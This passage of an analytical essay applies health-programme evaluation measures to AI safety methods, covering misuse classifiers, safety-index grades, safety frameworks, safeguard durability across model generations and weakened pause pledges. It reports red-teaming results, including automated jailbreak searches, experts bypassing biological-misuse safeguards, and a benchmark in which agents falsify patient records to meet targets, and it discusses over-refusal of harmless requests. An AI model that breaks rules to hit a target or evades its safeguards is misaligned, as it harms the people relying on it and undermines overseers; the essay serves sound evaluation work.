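The 56% already accounts for adoption, because it is a share of the use at all nine developers and counts use at the other six as not reached. Multiplying by the 33% as well would give about 9% and count adoption twice. The West Virginia weight programme had the same overlap between its gyms and its members. An evaluator who wants adoption as a separate factor would need to weight it by use, which gives 70%, and define reach as the 80% coverage within the adopting companies.

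The 33% is still worth reporting, because it tells her that six companies have yet to agree. It just doesn't belong in this product.

The assumption that harm is spread evenly is probably wrong. Scammers may prefer developers with few safeguards, and a company that declines this filter may have declined others. If 60% of the harm arises at the other six developers, only 40% arises where the filter could help:

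harm averted = 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.16, or 16%

Reach is still 56%, but the covered use is no longer representative of harmful use. The same problem can occur within the three companies. If scammers have moved to the companies' older products, the filter covers 80% of traffic but much less than 80% of the harm.

Even the 16% figure holds only if scammers stopped by the filter give up. They may open accounts with another developer instead, and if half of the averted harm happens elsewhere, the net figure falls to 8%. Smoking programmes have no real equivalent, since one person quitting doesn't cause another to start. Such displacement is realistic for AI, because safeguards vary widely between developers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the strength of misuse safeguards at four developers differed by more than a hundredfold. Displacement matters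 much less for accidents, because a user who receives safer medical advice has no reason to seek less safe advice elsewhere.

Any average can mislead when misuse is rare and catastrophic. Scams do harm a little at a time, so stopping 16% of them is worthwhile. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one developer to provide it. If all nine models could provide that help, safeguards on three would offer little protection against someone willing to try the rest.

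Adoption for this risk, however, should be measured only among developers whose models could help cause the harm. If those are just the three adopters, adoption is three out of three. That share may soon fall, because the other six developers will keep improving their models.

### The 2026 Index grades

Real data on adoption come mostly from organisations that grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine. A panel of seven experts judged them on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey that companies could choose to answer. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, averaged the panel's grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is a fail:

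| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The nine scores average 1.27, a D. This average counts every company equally, as an adoption rate does. If the top three had 70% of all use, as in the invented example, weighting by use would raise the average to about 1.85, a C-. The weighted average describes the typical conversation rather than the typical company.

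A grade mixes many practices and depends on the panel's standards, so it can't be read as an adoption rate. In the last column, for example, the adoption rate for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks, depends on the grade chosen as the cutoff. Four of the nine companies have adopted a framework if the cutoff is a C-, and seven have if it is a D-. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework and received their marks largely because of Chinese regulation. Counting published frameworks is simpler and gives five out of nine, or 56%.

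Companies that disclose more also give the panel more to reward, so some of Anthropic's lead may reflect better documentation. But the panel's governance grades (B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI) suggest this isn't the only reason.

### Twelve frameworks and what they promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, offers another denominator. Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 (60%) had done so. That is close to the 56% from the Index, but the groups differ. The signatories include small developers such as Magic but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. Because all 20 had promised to publish a framework, their rate is weak evidence about companies that made no such promise.

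METR also counted how many of the 12 frameworks contain each element. All 12 describe safeguards for models in use, so by this count every framework publisher has adopted them. Eleven describe security against model theft, and eight give conditions for halting development.

A closer reading produces much lower figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% on one it covered moderately well, and 100% on one it covered completely. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

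Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security, was 21%, even though every framework mentioned safeguards. Reviews of RE-AIM studies found a similar drop once reviewers checked for specific items.

The most useful figure for adoption is Stelling and colleagues' "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best company on each criterion. It was 54%, triple the median, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying commitments that competitors have already made. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Governance may be easier to copy than other areas because older industries have worked out how to do it. For risk analysis the ceiling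 was only 39%, so there was less to copy.

The 54% is a reasonable target only if practices from different companies fit together and a small developer can afford all of them. It is also a score for documents, so a company could reach it by copying text. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the technology company that came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

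### Adoption without evidence of delivery

A published framework shows that a developer has adopted a safety method, but not whether it carries the method out, just as a clinic's signed agreement to run a smoking cessation programme doesn't show whether the nurses made the calls.

Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A company may also do more than it has promised in public. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores could underrate such a company and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

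Outsiders have few ways to tell these cases apart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that external checks of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits. They cite an earlier study that found that voluntary commitments were unevenly fulfilled. The Index panel considers public commitments an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Some companies have also weakened their commitments since publishing them.

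An auditor with access to a developer's systems could see which safeguards were running on which products, much as an evaluator can check a clinic's patient records. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, calls for more study of the leading AI laboratories and of how interventions work in practice. Until evaluators get that access, they can fill in the adoption row for many safety methods but have to leave much of the implementation row blank.

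### Scoring misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers are among the better-documented safeguards. A misuse classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks users' requests or the model's answers and blocks those that would help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Suppose an evaluator tried to score the classifiers that guard against biological misuse, using only public evidence.

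For adoption, she could start with *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis of models released in mid-2025. Four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) had said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and all four reported using classifiers or filters. The adoption rate depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Developers | Rate with four adopters |
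|---|---|---|
| Developers that said their models might be dangerous | 4 | 100% |
| Companies in the 2026 Index | 9 | 44% |
| Companies with a published framework | 12 | 33% |

The 100% depends on each developer's own judgment of whether its model can help with a weapon. A developer whose model can't help doesn't need this safeguard and is rightly left out of the denominator, but one that never tests for dangerous capabilities has none to report and is left out too. In the 2026 Index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment, so their absence from the first row is weak evidence that their models were harmless. An outside body would have to test every developer's models to establish which developers are eligible.

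The numerator is uncertain too. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly outlined how their classifiers fitted into their safeguards and published some evidence of the classifiers' strength. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, and xAI had not explained what it meant by "filters". If the evaluator counted only developers that had described a classifier in reasonable detail, she would find two adopters, or 22% of the companies in the Index.

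A developer can appear to have adopted this safeguard when it uses a different one. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons. Developers can achieve this through training without a separate classifier, so the refusal rate doesn't show that Meta uses one. The rate is also closer to a measure of efficacy than of effectiveness, because it depends on which requests the testers chose.

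Reach is mostly unknown. A developer may run a classifier on its public chatbot but not for some business customers, or relax it for approved biologists. If a classifier covered all chatbot traffic and 60% of business traffic, and the two were equally large, it would reach 80% of the combined traffic. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major version of a service, because the same model can have different protection on different platforms. If developers also published each version's share of traffic, anyone could calculate reach this way.

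Reach is harder to score for models that people can download. The developer's classifier runs on the developer's computers, so it doesn't cover copies run elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that developers of downloadable models may need different safeguards from those that keep their models on their own servers. Nobody knows how much the downloaded copies are used, so an evaluator can't estimate the denominator for these models.

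The evidence on effectiveness is encouraging but indirect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe content filters as very effective at reducing misuse and accidental harm, though vulnerable to some attacks. Evaluators would like to know how many attacks the classifiers have prevented, but there is no way to count them. Counting blocked requests is a poor substitute, because some come from students or vaccine researchers, and some from people who would have failed anyway or who found help elsewhere. GovAI wants developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless requests, which would at least measure one of the downsides for users.

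For implementation, Bengio and colleagues note that filters use extra computing power, but an evaluator would need each developer's own figures to judge the burden. It was also unclear in mid-2025 whether some companies kept their classifiers running all the time.

So the evaluator has a range for adoption and some test results but is missing figures for reach and cost, and can't multiply these into one number. A profile that marks the missing figures would at least show developers what to publish.

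### Whether uneven adoption could backfire

There is an argument that partial adoption of a safeguard could leave the world worse off than no adoption. If so, a developer that declines a safeguard may do more than limit the good that safeguard does.

On this argument, a developer that runs more tests and fixes more failures releases its models later and may turn down profitable contracts. Without a law requiring new safety methods, careful developers will adopt them more often than reckless ones, so each new method slows the careful developers a little more. A small lead can then grow, because more capable models attract more investment and do more of the work of building their successors. Researchers who invent new safeguards could therefore help a reckless developer take the lead.

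A rough calculation shows what this would require. Suppose careful developers have 70% of all use and cause one unit of harm per unit of use, while reckless developers have 30% and cause two. Total harm is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 2, or 1.3. A safeguard that halves harm at the careful developers lowers the total to 0.95 if nobody changes developer. If the safeguard also costs them customers, and *s* is the share they keep, then:

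total harm = *s* × 0.5 + (1 − *s*) × 2

This exceeds the original 1.3 only if *s* falls below about 47%, so the careful developers would have to lose a third of their share before the safeguard did more harm than good. But if the reckless developers were ten times, rather than twice, as harmful as the careful ones originally were, a fall from 70% to 66% would be enough. The same calculation applies to a catastrophe if *s* is the chance that a careful developer builds the most powerful system first. The argument therefore depends on how much the safeguard slows its adopters and how much more dangerous the reckless developers are.

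The companies take the competitive problem seriously. The mid-2025 analysis of safeguards quotes clauses from the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that tie their own precautions to what competitors do. OpenAI's clause allowed it to reduce safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Such clauses limit how far a careful company can fall behind, but they also make adoption decisions interdependent. One company's refusal can weaken protection at three others, and an adoption rate doesn't capture that effect.

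The weakest part of the argument is the claim that safety work seriously delays a developer. Some methods add little delay. For example, a classifier runs alongside a finished model, so its engineers can build it while others are still training the model. The three companies with the best Index grades are also among the leaders in capability, which would be surprising if safety work slowed developers down a lot. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because rich companies can afford both safety and capability work, and these three might be further ahead without the safety work.

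Safety can also attract customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. A developer that resolved those doubts would probably sell more. This incentive is strongest for harms that fall on the customer. A business has a clear reason to pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but less reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers from a weapon.

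Research can narrow the gap between developers as well as widen it. A cheaper classifier reduces the disadvantage of using one, and reluctant companies may adopt it if it is cheap enough. The argument that research widens the gap applies mainly to research that adds expensive new steps.

Its supporters usually conclude that governments should require safeguards from all developers, and the Singapore Consensus partly agrees. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. But governments can only require safeguards that someone has invented, which is a reason to pursue research and regulation together.

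According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. That should increase the number of frameworks, but it may also encourage vague ones, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to little. A legal minimum for the content would reduce that incentive.

Nobody seems to have measured how many days a particular safeguard adds to a release, or how many customers a developer loses by using it. Developers could record both as part of the cost of implementation, and an evaluator could then compare the loss with the break-even share.

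## Scoring AI safety methods on maintenance across model generations

A clinic can run the same stop-smoking programme for years with much the same staff and patients. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. For each new model, its engineers have to carry over a safety method, rebuild it or leave it out.

As with health programmes, maintenance covers both whether the method still reduces harm on later models and whether developers still apply it.

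### Generations instead of months

A model generation is one major release in a developer's line of models. Suppose two developers use the same filter, which loses a fifth of its effect each time the underlying model changes. One developer releases a model every four months and the other once a year. After a year, the first developer's filter has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of its original effect, and the second's has 80%. The filter is equally durable per generation at both companies, but an evaluator who counted months would think it lasted better at the second. If she followed the six-month convention at the second company, she would find no loss, because the model would not have changed yet.

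A related problem is that some studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic (2026) reports this problem with studies like the laboratory trial it supported to help judge whether its models posed a biological risk.

A safeguard can still weaken over the months within a single model generation, because attackers learn and share what they find. An evaluator should therefore test it when the model is released and again shortly before the model is replaced.

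She also has to decide in advance what counts as a generation. One of the studies below compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.7, although Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in between. A filter that keeps 80% of its effect per release would keep 64% over those two releases. Counting them as one generation would make the filter seem to lose 36% of its effect per release instead of 20%.

In the invented example of nine developers, three companies adopted a filter that averted 28% of all harm. If the filter keeps 80% of its effect per generation, it halves harm at first but reduces it by only 25.6% after three generations:

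harm averted = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.256 = 0.14, or 14%

This assumes that all three companies keep the filter on the same share of their traffic and never repair it. If one of them, which accounts for 30% of all use, also drops the filter, the calculation becomes 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.256, or 8%.

The 80% is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real figure for any safety method. Researchers have instead compared whole models to see whether new releases are safer than the ones they replace.

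### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. A program searched for prompts that would make each model produce harmful answers. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not refuse and another AI model judged its answer harmful.

| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
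|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

An evaluator who compared only the first and last generations would report an improvement and miss the setback in Gemma 3. The overall rate also hides differences between types of harm. Gemma 4 was much better than Gemma 1 at resisting cybercrime requests, but much worse on misinformation.

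Mitra ran the search only three times per model. All three results for Gemma 3 were higher than every result for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, but three runs are too few for statistical significance. The harm labels are also uncertain, because a larger AI judge agreed with only 34 of the 46 it checked. Still, Gemma 3 also did worst when Mitra used 400 standard prompts without the search.

Mitra then tried each generation's attacks on the other three generations, and between 1.4% and 7.9% of them succeeded. An evaluator who measured maintenance by reusing the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen their success rate fall from 19% to less than 7%. She would have concluded that the new model was safer, but a new search for attacks on Gemma 3 found that it was probably more vulnerable.

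### Nine successors under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break rules to meet a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify the other patients' records. Every scenario has two versions, one that demands the result and one that only makes it desirable.

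For nine product lines, they compared a model from 2025 with a successor. Four AI judges scored each run, and the table gives the share of runs in which the agent deliberately broke a rule:

| Product line | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% |
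| MiniMax | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Five rates fell and four rose, so the average rose only slightly, from 31% to 33%. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would explain. For GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, the fall in the rate could be chance, but the average severity of the agents' conduct fell by more than chance would explain.

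With about 80 runs per model, the test can miss a moderate change, so the other lines may have improved or worsened undetected. The scenarios are also artificial, and no human checked the judges' scores. Li and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to compare versions of a model, not to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Human ratings of eight models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to eight models that accept images as well as text, two from each of four developers. Human judges rated how harmful the answers were, producing 82,256 ratings.

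The attack success rate rose from 19% to 27% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from 9% to 19% between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives different rates for the older models, and using those would make the increases for GPT and Claude larger and remove Qwen's improvement.

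Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. A stricter second group could have made the newer models look worse, but it would probably have done so for all four developers, and two of them improved. Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large also differ in size, so the difference in their results may be due more to size than to generation.

Claude had the lowest rate of the four in both rounds, but its rate doubled from the first to the second. An evaluator would therefore score it well on effectiveness and poorly on maintenance.

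The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Their developers may have wanted this, because a model that refuses too readily is less useful. All 726 prompts were attempts to get a harmful answer, so the study can't show whether the newer models became more helpful with harmless requests.

### Stable habits within a family

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 downloadable models, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that refusal behaviour varied less within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the share of harmless prompts refused rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts throughout. Qwen models rarely refused harmless prompts in any generation.

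Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that developers' safety training shapes these habits more than a model's size does. But they had data on only a few generations per family, and the difference between families was not statistically significant. They do not claim that the pattern will hold for future models.

The audit used fixed sets of prompts, whereas Mitra's program kept searching for weak points. A safeguard could lose much of its strength and still block the fixed prompts. This difference may explain some of the contrast with Gemma.

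Stability can also mean that a fault persists. On a test made up largely of borderline requests, Llama 3 refused 11% of the harmless ones and Qwen 2.5 refused 0.8%, although both almost never gave harmful answers. If Llama's successors refuse harmless requests as often, their developer is maintaining a side effect along with the benefit.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a much larger improvement in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its experts tested how long it took to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

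The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations". But the institute did not say that both systems came from the same developer. If they didn't, the comparison may mainly show that one developer invested more in safeguards than the other. The institute found large differences of that kind even among recent releases.

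The result also covers only two systems and one of the best-defended kinds of misuse. The experts eventually got past both sets of safeguards, as they did with every system they tested.

According to the institute, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack; ability accounted for about 10% of the variation. A developer therefore can't count on a more capable model to be harder to misuse.

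### Isolating one method

None of these comparisons measures how well a particular safety method lasts. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, for example, Google also made the model larger and added the ability to process images. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted the earlier safety training, but he notes that different training data, a changed safety recipe or a more capable model could also explain the result. He can't separate these explanations without details of how Google trained the models.

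An AI system can also become safer overall while one of its safeguards gets weaker. Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks half of those it would have answered, so 30% of all harmful requests get through. In the next generation, the model refuses 70%, but the filter's block rate falls by two-fifths, to 30%. Now 21% get through.

To isolate the filter, a developer could test each release in three ways: without the filter, with the original filter unchanged, and with a version retrained for the new model. The results might look like this:

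| Harmful requests that get through | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| With the original filter | 20% | 18% | 34% |
| With a retrained filter | 20% | 15% | 25% |

The original filter cuts the harm by 50%, then 40%, then 32%, so it keeps 80% of its effect from one generation to the next. An evaluator who had only the second row would think the filter had improved slightly at the second release, because the figure falls from 20% to 18%. The retrained filter still halves the harm at the third release, but more requests get through than at the first because the model itself has become easier to misuse.

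Testing the unchanged filter shows how long the benefit lasts if engineers do nothing more, much as a follow-up after the last phone call shows whether a patient can manage without the clinic. If the developer keeps working on the method, the results for the retrained filter show the benefit it gets. Retraining takes time and computing power at every release, and these are counted under implementation.

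The testers would need to look for new attacks on each release, with the same time and budget, because old attacks carry over poorly. Mitra recommends at least five runs per model instead of three. The testers should also count the harmless requests that the filter blocks, because a filter could otherwise appear to keep its effect by blocking more of everything.

The test is fairly easy to run on a filter, since engineers can switch it off in a private copy of the system. It is much harder to run on a method that is part of the model's training, because the developer would have to train each model twice, once with the method and once without. That may be affordable only for small models. Outsiders could run the test on downloadable models, but for most leading models they would need the developer's help.

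### Pledges to pause

Continued use is easier to check when the method is a public promise. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did.

Calculating a continuation rate requires knowing how many developers had made such a pledge. The closest available figure is from METR, which counted eight published safety frameworks in December 2025 that gave conditions for halting development. If the four developers were among those eight and the others changed nothing, half the pledges remained unchanged.

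Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes a reply only from Mistral, which was not one of the four. Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises open models.

Anthropic had explained its own change five months earlier. Its original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this requirement with measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry.

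Anthropic's reasons were that tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

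The third reason is the most persuasive, because a promise that a company can't afford to keep offers little protection. The first is weaker, because being unable to tell whether a model is dangerous could equally be a reason to pause sooner.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that, and the pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause. The new policy adds other measures, including public risk reports every three to six months, which help outsiders judge the danger but don't oblige anyone to stop. It would therefore be generous to call the change de-implementation in the sense of replacing a method with one at least as good.

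Developers have since slowed down without such a pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a temporary slowdown that included a two-week pause in part of the company's training. OpenAI acted after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

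On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. That article and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a delay in release, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. The difference matters because staff can use a finished model inside the company before it is released to the public.

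An evaluator should therefore record separately whether a developer still promises to pause and whether it pauses when the occasion arises. By mid-2026 the four developers scored worse on promising to pause than they once had, though two of them have since provided some evidence of whether they pause in practice. Pauses of two and six weeks are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required a year-long pause. Berkowitz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without creating a serious security risk.

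Other methods have lasted better. Anthropic reports that it introduced classifiers against chemical and biological misuse for relevant models in May 2025 and was still improving them in February 2026. This is the company's own account, though an auditor could check it.

### When a changed method is still the same one

A safety method, like a clinic's protocol, can become outdated. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said its original safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

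Anthropic has kept its constitution in use by revising it. The constitution describes how Claude models should behave, and the company uses it in training. In January 2026, as Anthropic explained in *Claude's new constitution*, it replaced a list of separate principles with a text that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

This is still the same method if it keeps its key functions. The veterans' health projects used that test to tell an adaptation from an omission. If the key function is to train a model on a written account of good behaviour, the rewrite changed only the form, and Anthropic has maintained the method. But if the function is to give the model short rules that outsiders can easily check, the rewrite may have weakened it, because explanations leave more to the model's judgement.

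As with health programmes, it helps to write down the functions in advance. Developers benefit from defining them loosely, so someone outside the company should at least review the list.

Even if the method counts as the same, results from the old version may not apply to the new one. The evaluator would need to measure the effect again, ideally by training two small models that differ only in their constitution. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed as a future goal systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, so there was better evidence that the method was still in use than that its effect had lasted.

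Anthropic's scaling policy shows why a method's name is a poor guide to whether the method was maintained. The company published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, but the requirement to pause ended with version 3.0. An evaluator who looked only for a policy of that name would find unbroken use and miss this change.

Smaller revisions can also add up. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against. Anthropic called this revision minor. Seven revisions that each kept 90% of a policy's requirements might all look minor, but only 48% of the original would remain. Comparing each version with the first, as well as with the one before it, would reveal the loss.
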